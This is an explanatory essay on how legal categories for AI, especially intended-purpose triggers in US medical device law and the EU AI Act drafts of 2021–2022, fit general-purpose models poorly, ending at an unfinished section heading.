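# How legal categories for AI broke down when general-purpose models arrived

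## How laws sort AI systems, and what generality changes

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly by dividing it into categories, usually by purpose, and attaching duties to each one. Software that screens job applicants falls under one set of rules, software that calculates a drug dose under another, and a word processor under almost none. General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly. One company trains such a model, many others build products on it, and the same model may be used in the hiring tool, the dosing tool and the word processor.

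A legal category has a trigger, which is a fact about a product, a use or a company that makes a duty apply. If a rule requires anyone who sells software for diagnosing disease to test it on patients first, the trigger is "for diagnosing disease" and the seller's duty is to test. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, draws on European and American legal principles to list what a good legal definition needs. It should not include cases that need no regulation (over-inclusion) or leave out cases that do (under-inclusion). People without expert knowledge should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have, and it should remain usable as technology changes. Schuett judges that the term "artificial intelligence" meets these requirements poorly, because it is vague and covers game-playing programs that need no regulation. Lawmakers therefore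 need a narrower trigger, and their choice matters a great deal once a single piece of software can do many jobs.

### One task or many

A tumour detector is a good example of the older kind of AI. Its developers collect brain scans, and doctors label each one as showing a tumour or not. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the doctors' labels. The developers hold back some of the labelled scans to count the model's mistakes afterwards. The finished product can only label scans. Developers of such models needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every further task, as *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains.

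Developers first train a general-purpose AI model on a much less specific task, predicting missing words in an enormous quantity of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers (engineers call this self-supervision). Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a model trained this way builds an internal representation of language that is useful for a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for. Developers can adjust the model further, for instance to follow instructions better, but they don't have to rebuild it for each new task.

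A few sentences of instruction are often enough to turn a general-purpose model into an applicant screener. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) did this with fourteen large language models (LLMs, general-purpose models that work mainly in text) from eight companies. The researchers told each model that it was a hiring manager, gave it a job posting and a candidate's profile, and had it answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

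The same chatbot, with no change to its software, might draft a birthday poem in the morning, rank job applications for a shop owner at noon, and in the evening suggest an insulin dose to a parent who types in a diabetic child's blood sugar reading. Researchers have already tested ChatGPT on a task similar to the last one. In *AI in Action*, Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026) entered the records of 60 patients with diabetes in pregnancy and had ChatGPT draw up starting insulin regimens. These averaged 13.3 units a day more than the patients' clinicians had prescribed.

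### Models and systems, providers and deployers

People use "chatbot" loosely for two things that laws increasingly treat separately, the model and the system. The model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture that connects them. By itself it is a large file. A system is the model plus whatever makes it usable, which is at minimum an interface that takes in questions and delivers answers, and often also filters, a search tool or a standing instruction. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes this distinction after a review of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The review found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. Under the proposed definitions, the chatbot is a general-purpose AI system built on a general-purpose AI model.

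The boundary between model and system can affect who is legally responsible. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case about an app called AlienChat, which produced obscene material. The court held the app's developers responsible, not the maker of the underlying model, because system components had led the model to produce the material.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or a system and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. Both definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. In the example, the company behind the chatbot is a provider, and the shop owner ranking applicants is a deployer. The parent is neither, because private use at home doesn't count, so what is probably the most dangerous request of the day has no deployer. If a start-up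 puts the same model into a hiring tool under its own brand, the start-up becomes the provider of that tool, while the company that developed the model remains the model's provider.

### What can set off a duty

Some triggers depend only on the technology. A rule can apply to systems built with a particular technique, such as Schuett's example of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A rule can also depend on what a model can do in tests, and a cutoff at a certain level of performance is called a capability threshold.

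A legal category can also depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Lawmakers have used 10^25 FLOP as a legal cutoff, known as a compute threshold. To reach it in a week, a company would need about 53,000 such chips running at full speed.

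Other triggers depend on where and how people use the software. Sector rules bind a bank or a hospital whatever software it runs. Some laws apply to particular types of service, such as search engines or social networks. A law can also list sensitive uses and cover any system meant for one of them. The European Commission's examples include systems that assess whether somebody can get a certain medical treatment, job or loan. A decision-based rule instead applies when AI makes or shapes a certain kind of decision about a person, so it can cover the shop owner's ranking even if nobody sold the chatbot for hiring.

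An entity-based rule, by contrast, applies to the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI.

The last trigger is intended purpose, the use the maker means a product to have. Regulators judge it from labels, instructions, advertising and similar evidence. The term in American device law is "intended use". Lawmakers can combine triggers in one statute. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. But much product law depends on intended purpose, and generality weakens that trigger more directly than the others.

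### What intended purpose takes for granted

Classifying a system by its intended purpose works tolerably well for a tumour detector because the maker knows and states what the product is for, its use stays the same after the sale, and its inputs and outputs are few enough to test.

The detector's maker knew what it was for. The maker chose the scans, paid to have them labelled and wrote the manual, all of which is evidence of the detector's purpose. Wang and colleagues note that developer and customer often worked together, so both could see roughly what might go wrong. The chatbot's maker can truthfully describe it as "an assistant for everyday tasks", but that description covers the poem, the ranking and the insulin dose, and a regulator learns nothing useful about any of them from it. The shop owner created the purpose of ranking applicants by typing the request.

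Chatbot makers probably know that people ask chatbots about insulin. Much of the disagreement is over whether a use that a company can foresee, but has not promoted, should count as one it intends. Wang and colleagues observe that the law has generally been reluctant to hold makers of general tools liable for what customers do with them. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone, but a chatbot, unlike a telephone, can suggest a dose.

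A chatbot's use can also change after release, because users can change it with a sentence and the provider can change it with an update. Ball and Ramakrishnan draw a comparison with drugs, which a company normally can't make riskier once it has made and shipped them. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher and Elliott, 2026) tested 23 chatbot models dating from 2023 onwards to see which would give substantive legal advice. Companies trained the early ones to avoid giving it, and have since reconfigured popular models to refuse less. The audit compares different models rather than following a single one through time, but someone who opens the same chatbot website every year would experience the difference as a change in a product they already had.

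The trouble is easiest to measure in testing. Evaluators of the detector know what a correct answer is and what kind of input to expect, and another team can repeat the test. This does not mean that such testing was always reliable.

Gstrein and colleagues mention a brain-tumour detector that did well on scans from one medical centre and markedly worse on similar scans from another. Testing the detector on scans from more centres is a clear remedy, but nobody can draw up a comparable list of what to test the chatbot on.

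A chatbot has no single failure rate for insulin advice that a regulator could use, because adding one phrase to the question can change the rate sharply. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of chatbots on simulated questions from people caring for a diabetic child with high blood sugar. Insulin keeps working for several hours, so a second dose soon after the first can push blood sugar dangerously low. An answer failed if it recommended an immediate dose without an adequate warning about insulin already in the body. On the basic questions, the failure rate ranged from 34.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's consumer chat interface. When the question mentioned that the child was on a regimen of background and mealtime insulin, the rate fell to 38.3% or lower in all four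 models tested through programming interfaces. When it mentioned a recent dose or meal, failures became very rare. Because the questions were simulated, these figures measure bad advice, not injuries.

In hiring, too, a model's bias can depend on what information it is given. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine general-purpose models score candidates for ten jobs, with cover letters by eleven AI writers, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators saw only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores depended the most on which AI had written them. When the evaluators also saw the CV, its scores depended on this the least. An employer who chose a screening model based on the letters-only test would have rejected the model that was most neutral in the more realistic setting.

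### Four questions to put to any category

Replacing intended purpose with another trigger doesn't necessarily help, because the new trigger may fail in some other way. Four questions are useful for comparing triggers.

A legal category should let developers tell before release whether it applies to their model. Training compute meets this test well because developers can estimate it before training begins. Capability meets it less well because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, developers generally can't measure what a model can do until they have trained it. A capability threshold can therefore govern release but is hard to apply to development.

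A compute threshold classifies a model the same way whether someone uses it to write a birthday poem or to work out an insulin dose. Wang and colleagues complain that rules aimed at general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and they would rather regulate applications and consequences. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that rules based on use can cover too much. If a rule covers anything that materially affects who gets a job, it may cover an employer who only has a language model help word the advertisement. Both complaints seem fair, but they call for opposite corrections, because a legal trigger can be too coarse to single out the uses that matter or so sensitive to use that it covers everything.

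A company may be able to avoid a legal category by changing its wording or its product's design. Where the maker's own words determine a product's purpose, a "not medical advice" disclaimer may be enough to keep a chatbot out of a medical category, even if it still suggests doses. Wang and colleagues give an example of avoidance by design. European rules covered crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to create commercially attractive crops outside the rules. Heim and Koessler think rules based on training compute are fairly hard to dodge, since a developer who uses less compute will generally end up with a less capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident, because newer models can make up for smaller training runs by using more computation on each answer. They also worry that rules triggered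 by dangerous properties would reward companies for not looking for them.

The last question is whether the duty falls on someone able to perform it. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an overall aim of the European proposals, which tried to give each obligation to the actor best placed to deal with the risk. With a chatbot, the necessary knowledge is split between the shop owner and the model's provider. The shop owner knows the job and can reread the applications, but can't find out why the model prefers one style of cover letter. The provider can investigate that, but knows nothing about the job. For the insulin dose, Healey and colleagues want patient-facing systems to check for recent insulin before offering advice, a check the system's provider could build in. The parent isn't a deployer, so nobody has that duty unless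 a provider does.

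## Intended use in medical device law before 2021

American medical device law is probably the best example of classification by purpose working as designed. In a 1935 report on the bill that became the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, senators wrote that "the use to which the product is to be put" would determine its legal category. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, still quoted that report in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal, when it last revised its rules on intended use.

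Since 1962, new drugs have needed FDA approval for safety and effectiveness, but devices had no comparable scheme until 1976. Tarver (2026) describes the origins of the device scheme in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*. President Nixon asked Congress for minimum standards for devices in 1969, and a government committee then recommended sorting them into three categories. Reports of harm from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, increased the pressure for a law.

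### The definition and the three classes

The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the definition of a device in section 201(h) of the Act. A device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, including a component or accessory, intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Articles listed in certain official drug compendia also count. A device must not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised, because a product that does is usually a drug.

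The same material can fall under the Act or outside it, depending on its intended use. The FDA has no authority over silicone for industrial use. But when a clinic operator injected liquid silicone into people to enlarge their buttocks or breasts, the government prosecuted under the Act. The evidence of intended use included what the operator had told the victims the silicone would do.

The U.S. *Medical Device Amendments of 1976* created three classes of devices. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices originally also needed a performance standard, but regulators now use a broader set of "special controls" instead. Class III devices need the FDA's approval before sale. A device belongs in class III if too little is known to rely on the lighter controls and it supports life, is substantially important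 in preventing harm to health, or poses a potentially unreasonable risk. A new kind of device automatically starts in class III unless it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market or the FDA agrees to move it to a lower class.

A device's intended use also determines how the FDA reviews it. Under the 1976 Act, the FDA judges safety and effectiveness for the people the device is meant for, under the conditions of use on its label, and weighs the benefits of that use against its risks. For example, a company that sells tongue depressors doesn't have to prove that they work as finger splints.

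Most class III devices need full premarket approval. Most class II devices need a lighter clearance, the 510(k), which is based on equivalence to an existing device. A third route, De Novo, is for new devices of low to moderate risk. Most class I devices need no review before sale.

### How the FDA proves what a product is for

The FDA has had a rule since 1952 to stop makers from escaping device regulation by keeping quiet about a product's purpose. The current version for devices, *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from what the company says, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

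Circumstances can outweigh a manufacturer's stated intent, as they did in a 1992 case about latex surgeons' gloves. The government wanted to condemn gloves and cornstarch from a rodent-infested building, and the manufacturer replied that it didn't intend the gloves for medical procedures. The court held that the gloves were devices because the only customer, the United States government, bought them solely for medical use, and the cornstarch was of a type used only with medical gloves.

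Disclaimers have also done little to protect sellers. The Federal Register notice describes a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, that sold synthetic drugs as incense and bath salts labeled "not for human consumption". A jury convicted the defendants, who knew why customers bought the products. For devices, the FDA's examples of evidence relevant to intended use include a product name such as "CardioCalm" and a stent whose size suits a use other than the one its maker claims.

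These cases are easier than they look, though. The glove maker had one customer with one use, and the Duluth shop's customers wanted its products for much the same reason. When millions of buyers use a product in different ways, the circumstances of sale don't show any particular intended use.

Some companies told the FDA that treating a product's design as evidence of its intended use would discourage products that can serve several uses. The agency disagreed and gave an example from software. If a company builds a medical function into its product but locks it, the FDA may leave that function out of its review, but the company must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. This works as long as the function is separate code that the company can lock.

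The hardest question was whether a maker's knowledge of a use showed that it intended that use. Doctors may lawfully use most devices "off-label", meaning for purposes the FDA hasn't authorised, and makers often know that they do. According to the National Law Review, under the earlier wording that knowledge could itself be evidence of a new intended use. The FDA proposed a change in 2015 and issued a final rule in 2017, but companies petitioned against it and the relevant parts never took effect.

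Under the 2021 revision, the FDA will not treat a company as intending an unapproved use based "solely" on its knowledge that health care providers are using or prescribing the device that way. One commenter wanted "solely" deleted because it implied that such knowledge could still count alongside other evidence, but the FDA kept the word to preserve that meaning.

A footnote to the 2021 notice limits this protection to products already lawfully on sale for at least one medical use. The wording also covers only use by health care providers, not by patients. A company that knows the public uses its product medically therefore can't rely on the protection if the product has never been lawfully sold for a medical use.

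### Two provisions for products with many uses

Some laboratory equipment has both medical and non-medical uses. A centrifuge, for example, can spin blood samples in a hospital or river water in an environmental laboratory. A 1977 provision in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for device establishments*, 21 CFR 807.65(c), exempts makers of "general purpose articles such as chemical reagents or laboratory equipment" from registering with the FDA. To qualify, the articles must have uses generally known to people trained in using them, and the maker must not label or promote them for medical purposes.

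If the maker advertises the centrifuge for preparing patients' samples, it becomes a device under a companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General purpose laboratory equipment labeled or promoted for a specific medical use*. Even then, it is in class I and needs no premarket notification. The requirements are light, presumably because a trained person still stands between the equipment and the patient. The exemption covers the maker's duty to register and doesn't change the definition of a device.

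Congress went further for software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added section 520(o) to the device law, now in the U.S. Code, which removes several kinds of software function from the definition altogether. Billing, appointment scheduling and fitness encouragement unrelated to disease are out, and so are many electronic patient records. The most disputed exclusion concerns clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide what to do for a patient. It is outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

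1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's details or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
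4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

Software that warns a doctor about two interacting drugs and shows the guideline behind the warning could meet all four criteria, but not if it sends the warning to a patient instead, because a patient isn't a health care professional.

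The exclusion applies to each function separately. If a product combines a scheduling tool with a diagnostic tool, the FDA regulates only the diagnostic tool, though it may examine how the scheduling tool affects the diagnostic one. Congress also allowed the government to return some excluded functions to the definition of a device if it finds that they would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. To do so, the government must publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment.

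### A wrist-fracture detector, step by step

OsteoDetect, a program from the American company Imagen, looks for broken wrists on X-rays. The FDA permitted its sale in 2018, and its history shows each part of the scheme in use.

The first question in the FDA's online guide for software is whether the function is intended for diagnosing or treating disease or another condition. OsteoDetect detects fractures, which is diagnosis, so it is potentially a device. The Cures Act excludes some decision support software from the device category, but OsteoDetect fails the first criterion because it analyses medical images, regardless of what it explains to the doctor. The FDA takes the same view of image analysis in its latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

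The FDA then determined OsteoDetect's class through De Novo review because it was a new type of product. Imagen submitted two studies, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. One compared the algorithm's performance on 1,000 X-ray images with that of three orthopaedic hand surgeons, and the other had 24 health care providers review 200 cases. According to a digest of the FDA file by the consultancy Innolitics, readers' specificity, the share of unbroken wrists they correctly identified as unbroken, rose from 88.9% without the software to 91.4% with it.

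The authorisation was as narrow as the test, covering only adults aged 22 and over with a suspected fracture of the distal radius, the wrist end of the larger forearm bone. The FDA described the program as an aid that doesn't replace the clinician's reading of the X-ray.

When Imagen then wanted to cover more bones, it had to submit a separate product, FractureDetect, to the FDA. The agency received the application on 9 December 2019 and cleared it on 30 July 2020 (FDA, 2020). FractureDetect covers twelve parts of the body, from the ankle to the shoulder, and Imagen tested it on 11,970 X-rays. It found 95.1% of the fractures and correctly reported no fracture in 89.3% of the images without one. The wider purpose led to a new review and a much larger test, which is how the category ought to work. This was feasible because the twelve body parts could be listed.

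### Europe's version and the international risk grid

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, defines a device's "intended purpose" by what the manufacturer provides in the label, the instructions, promotional material and statements, and the clinical evaluation. The definition has no counterpart to the American "circumstances" of distribution, so the manufacturer's own account matters more. The regulation's preamble adds that software for general purposes is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

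The leading European case on software, C-329/16, arose under the previous directive. Snitem, a French trade association for medical technology companies, and Philips France challenged a decree that required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe. France could not impose its own certification on software that was already a medical device with the European CE mark. In December 2017, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a software function that uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even if the software never acts directly on the body. Functions that only store or transmit data were not medical devices, even within the same program.

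Both legal systems thus came to classify software function by function, but they could classify the same function differently. A drug-interaction checker for doctors is a device under *Snitem*, while the Cures Act can exclude it if the doctor can review the basis for its recommendations.

Regulators had already tried to agree on how risky such functions are. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which includes the American and European authorities, published a grid for "software as a medical device", meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. The grid assigns software to a category based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output in care, and Category IV carries the most risk.

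| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

"Driving" management includes helping a clinician reach a diagnosis, while "informing" it means offering options or background. OsteoDetect would probably be in category II, because it helps diagnose a serious but not critical condition. When a maker states that its software covers several conditions, the software goes in the highest category that applies. This rule is sensible for a detector of twelve kinds of fracture, but it would put every function of software for all medical conditions in category IV, including a reminder about hay fever tablets.

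### Software that changes after approval

The first serious strain came from software that might change after review. A company generally needs a new clearance to change a cleared device if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it alters the intended use in a major way. That rule suits a redesigned catheter, but the developers of a fracture detector may want to retrain it every few months as new X-rays arrive, and each review could take longer than the time between retrainings.

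The AI devices that the FDA had authorised by April 2019 were typically "locked", meaning they gave the same result each time for the same input. In a discussion paper that month, the agency proposed letting companies describe future changes in advance. A company would state in one document what it expected to change, and in a second how it would collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. If the FDA accepted both, the company could make those changes without applying again for each one. Congress added the idea to the device law in December 2022, under the name "predetermined change control plan".

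For a wrist-fracture detector, such a plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of X-ray machine, provided the updated model reached a stated accuracy on a fixed set of test images. It would not normally let the company extend the detector to ankles, because the FDA's guidance expects planned changes to keep a device within its intended use. The plans allow a device's software to change, but they still need a fixed purpose to test each new version against. The FDA acknowledged in a 2024 briefing for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, that it may find it hard to classify a device whose intended use is not well defined.

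## The EU AI Act's first drafts, 2021 to 2022

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a general law on AI, structured like a product safety law. According to its *Explanatory Memorandum*, a system's risk class would depend on its intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation". As under the Medical Device Regulation, that purpose depended largely on what the provider said about the system, but the AI proposal also counted the provider's technical documentation.

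### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted "specific uses of AI" into four levels of risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems could go on sale only if they met detailed requirements. Providers of some other systems, including chatbots, had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. Everything else was minimal risk and carried no new duties.

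A system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a safety part of a product, such as a machine or a toy, or itself be a product, such as a medical device, if existing law required an outside body to assess that product. It could also be high-risk if its use appeared in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and immigration. The Commission could add uses to the list, but only within those areas.

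Providers of high-risk systems had to manage risks, check their training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Before sale, they also had to complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets the law's requirements. They could do this themselves for most uses in Annex III.

A system's intended purpose also limited how much testing Article 9 required, since testing did not have to "go beyond what is necessary to achieve that purpose". Only providers of high-risk systems had to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A use that a provider could foresee but did not intend might therefore add to the provider's duties, but it couldn't make the system high-risk.

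The proposal had no rule for general-purpose systems, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, then one of the best language models, in June 2020. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, attribute the gap to path dependence, meaning that earlier choices constrained later ones. In a White Paper of February 2020, before GPT-3 came out, the Commission had decided to judge AI by sector and intended use, and it kept to that approach. They also think that public debate had led lawmakers to picture AI as statistical scoring software. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that American judges and probation officers used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Classifying by intended purpose works quite well for a program like COMPAS, which calculated its general score from six variables.

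The draft fit the chatbot badly because it judged risk by a system's intended purpose. The chatbot's maker offered it as an assistant for everyday tasks, which was not a high-risk purpose, so the maker only had to ensure that people knew they were talking to an AI, unless this was obvious. Annex III listed screening job applicants as high-risk, but only for systems "intended to be used" that way, and the maker did not intend it. The shop owner who ranked applicants with the chatbot was a "user" under the draft (a "deployer" in the final Act), but had no high-risk duties because the system was not high-risk. The draft did not apply to the parent who asked about insulin, because it excluded private, non-professional use.

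By contrast, the start-up that sold a hiring tool built on the same model was the provider of a high-risk system and bore all the duties. Article 10 required the training data for such systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", but another company had chosen the data, and the start-up might never see them. Market surveillance authorities could also demand full access to those data. Many governments considered some of the requirements too strict even for companies that trained their own models. Complete and error-free data seemed almost impossible in most cases, according to a November 2021 progress report to the Council of the EU.

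### Slovenia's exclusion, November 2021

Ministers from the national governments negotiate legislation in the Council of the EU. The governments take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the one holding it writes the compromise drafts. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of 2021 and circulated a partial redraft on 29 November, after 18 governments had sent written comments. This redraft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a on general-purpose systems.

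Under the article's first paragraph, releasing or using a general-purpose system did not by itself bring that system under the Act. Under the second, a person became the provider if they put such a system on the market under their own name, or used one, for a purpose that the Act regulated. The third applied the same rule to anyone who built a general-purpose system into a regulated product, whether or not they modified it, and the fourth applied the article to open-source systems too.

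The Slovenian drafters gave their reasoning in recital 70a. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but don't create duties themselves. The drafters wrote that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Since the law sorted systems by purpose, a system without one belonged to no category. The presidency also gave a practical reason in the progress report. A company could have little or no influence over whether somebody else's system complied, even if that system contained the company's technology. In the recital, the drafters asked makers of general-purpose systems to cooperate with the companies that built on them, but only "as appropriate".

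The chatbot's maker now had no duties under the high-risk rules and perhaps none at all, because the first paragraph exempted it from the whole Act, not just the high-risk chapter. Even the duty to tell people that they were talking to a machine was in doubt. Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) noted in *Proposed EU AI Act* that the Act's list of banned practices, unlike Annex III, did not depend on intended use, so they couldn't tell how the bans applied to a system with no intended purpose.

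The second paragraph covered anyone who "uses" a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose, so on a literal reading the shop owner became the provider of a high-risk system. The shop owner had only typed one sentence into a chatbot, but would have had to document how the system worked and assess its conformity. The start-up remained a provider. The parent was probably still outside the Act, because medical software became high-risk only through device law, which depended on the manufacturer's purpose.

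Kazim and colleagues partly welcomed the exclusion because they found it hard to see how anyone could assess a system's impact without knowing its use. But they worried that the maker of a deepfake program might benefit by claiming to sell a general-purpose system, since the recital's examples of general functions included audio and video generation. They also observed that many AI products derive from a few general systems, so those systems might be the right place to regulate. Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, expected clearer rules and lighter burdens for developers, but warned of a "slippery slope towards protection gaps".

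### France's reversal, May 2022

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach within five months. Its text of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced Article 52a with three new articles. The stated aim was to divide responsibilities more fairly.

Article 4a gave general-purpose systems their own duties. The bans and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system also applied to these systems, which removed the doubt that Slovenia's draft had created. The rules applied whether a company sold a finished product or a pre-trained model that its customers would train further.

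Article 4b set out the duties for any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The provider had to manage risks, meet the data requirements, write technical documentation and instructions, and achieve adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. The drafters left out the requirements on logging and human oversight, presumably because these depend on the finished product. The provider would assess its own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years and monitor the system after sale. It also had to give other companies the information they needed to build high-risk products lawfully, though it could protect its trade secrets.

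The most radical provision, at the end of the article, required providers of general-purpose systems to read "intended purpose" in the borrowed requirements as "possible use" as a high-risk system. In the Commission's version of Article 9, a provider could stop testing once it had covered the purpose it had chosen. Under the new provision, a chatbot's maker would have had to consider ranking job applicants, marking exams, scoring loan applications and any other listed use the chatbot might plausibly have. Arguably, it would also have had to consider the insulin question, since dosing software can be a medical device.

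Article 4c exempted providers from Article 4b if they had explicitly excluded high-risk uses in their instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was not justified if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detected or heard of statistically significant trends of misuse had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

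Under Article 4c of the French draft, a maker's exclusion of certain uses failed if the maker had good reason to expect misuse. If the chatbot's maker had added "not for hiring, credit or medical decisions" to its terms, the exclusion would probably have failed, because a chatbot answers almost any request and its maker could hardly claim to expect that nobody would ask it to rank job applicants. The draft was stricter than American device law, where a company's knowledge that health care providers use its product off-label is not enough by itself to defeat an exclusion.

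The article was also hard to apply over time. If the maker excluded hiring in good faith and learned a year later that thousands of shops were using the chatbot to hire, the duty to prevent further misuse implied that the exclusion still stood. But the maker now had good reason to expect misuse, which implied that it no longer did. An exempt provider also had no duty under Article 4b to monitor its system after sale, so a company that preferred not to know about misuse could avoid looking for it. The final Act left Article 4c out, though European guidance revived a similar test in 2026.

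A valid exclusion also cancelled the duty to share information, since that duty was part of Article 4b. If the start-up built its hiring tool on an excluded model, it would have been the provider of a high-risk system but would have had no right to the maker's help. If the exclusion was invalid, both companies had duties, and the start-up could ask the maker for the information it needed. The shop owner's legal position depended on the rest of the Act, because the new articles dropped the Slovenian rule that turned a user into a provider.

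France also exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b. The EU defines these as companies with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. The exemption spared small developers from having to consider every possible use, but it also allowed a laboratory of fifty people to release a very capable model without any of the new duties. Start-ups building on that model would be no better off than under the Slovenian text.

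The definition of a general-purpose system was also broad. It covered any system that its provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation or question answering, and stated that such a system may be used in many contexts. A program that only transcribes speech would seem to qualify. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* argued that such definitions did too little to distinguish general-purpose systems from others. The Council nevertheless kept France's wording in its final position, as quoted by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

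### The Czech postponement, December 2022

The Czech presidency began its work in July 2022 with a debate on policy options and then went through several more drafts. The governments' ambassadors unanimously approved a text on 18 November. The Council of the EU announced on 6 December that ministers had adopted it that day as the Council's "general approach", its position for negotiations with the European Parliament.

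The text accepted France's principle that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but put off deciding how. According to the ambassadors' cover note in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the requirements would apply only once the Commission had specified them in an implementing act, a detailed rule that it adopts under powers granted by a law. The Commission would first have to consult, assess the likely impact, and take account of technical feasibility and the market. An autumn draft from the Council of the EU (2022) had added the peculiarities of the AI supply chain to these considerations. The Commission could also adopt further acts on what information makers had to give companies building on their systems.

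The ambassadors said they chose this instrument so that the member states would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. The delay also meant that lawmakers did not have to guess what general-purpose systems would look like by the time the law took effect, and the Commission could revise an implementing act more easily than a statute.

The chatbot's maker would face duties that nobody had yet written. Until the Commission acted, the maker had to do little beyond telling people that they were talking to a machine. The start-up with the hiring tool was bound by the ordinary high-risk rules from the day they applied, but did not necessarily have a settled right to information from upstream. A new Article 23a set out when other companies or people must take on a provider's responsibilities, and it might well have covered a shop owner who turned an everyday assistant into a hiring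 tool. The parent remained outside the rules because the text expressly exempted people using AI for non-professional purposes from all but some transparency duties.

Industry groups were unhappy too. Bitkom (2022), a German association of digital companies, wanted the legislators to decide such a central question themselves rather than leave it to the Commission, because so much depended on it for business. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the Business Software Alliance asked for more work on the definitions to "avoid legal uncertainty". Even a company that hoped for lenient rules might dislike the arrangement, since it could not tell before releasing a model what those rules would require.

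OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the ambassadors had agreed the text and six days before ministers adopted it. The governments in the Council had been arguing about general-purpose systems for a year by then. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers noticed the gap in the Act after ChatGPT became widely available, which may be true of the wider political debate.

### Upstream or downstream

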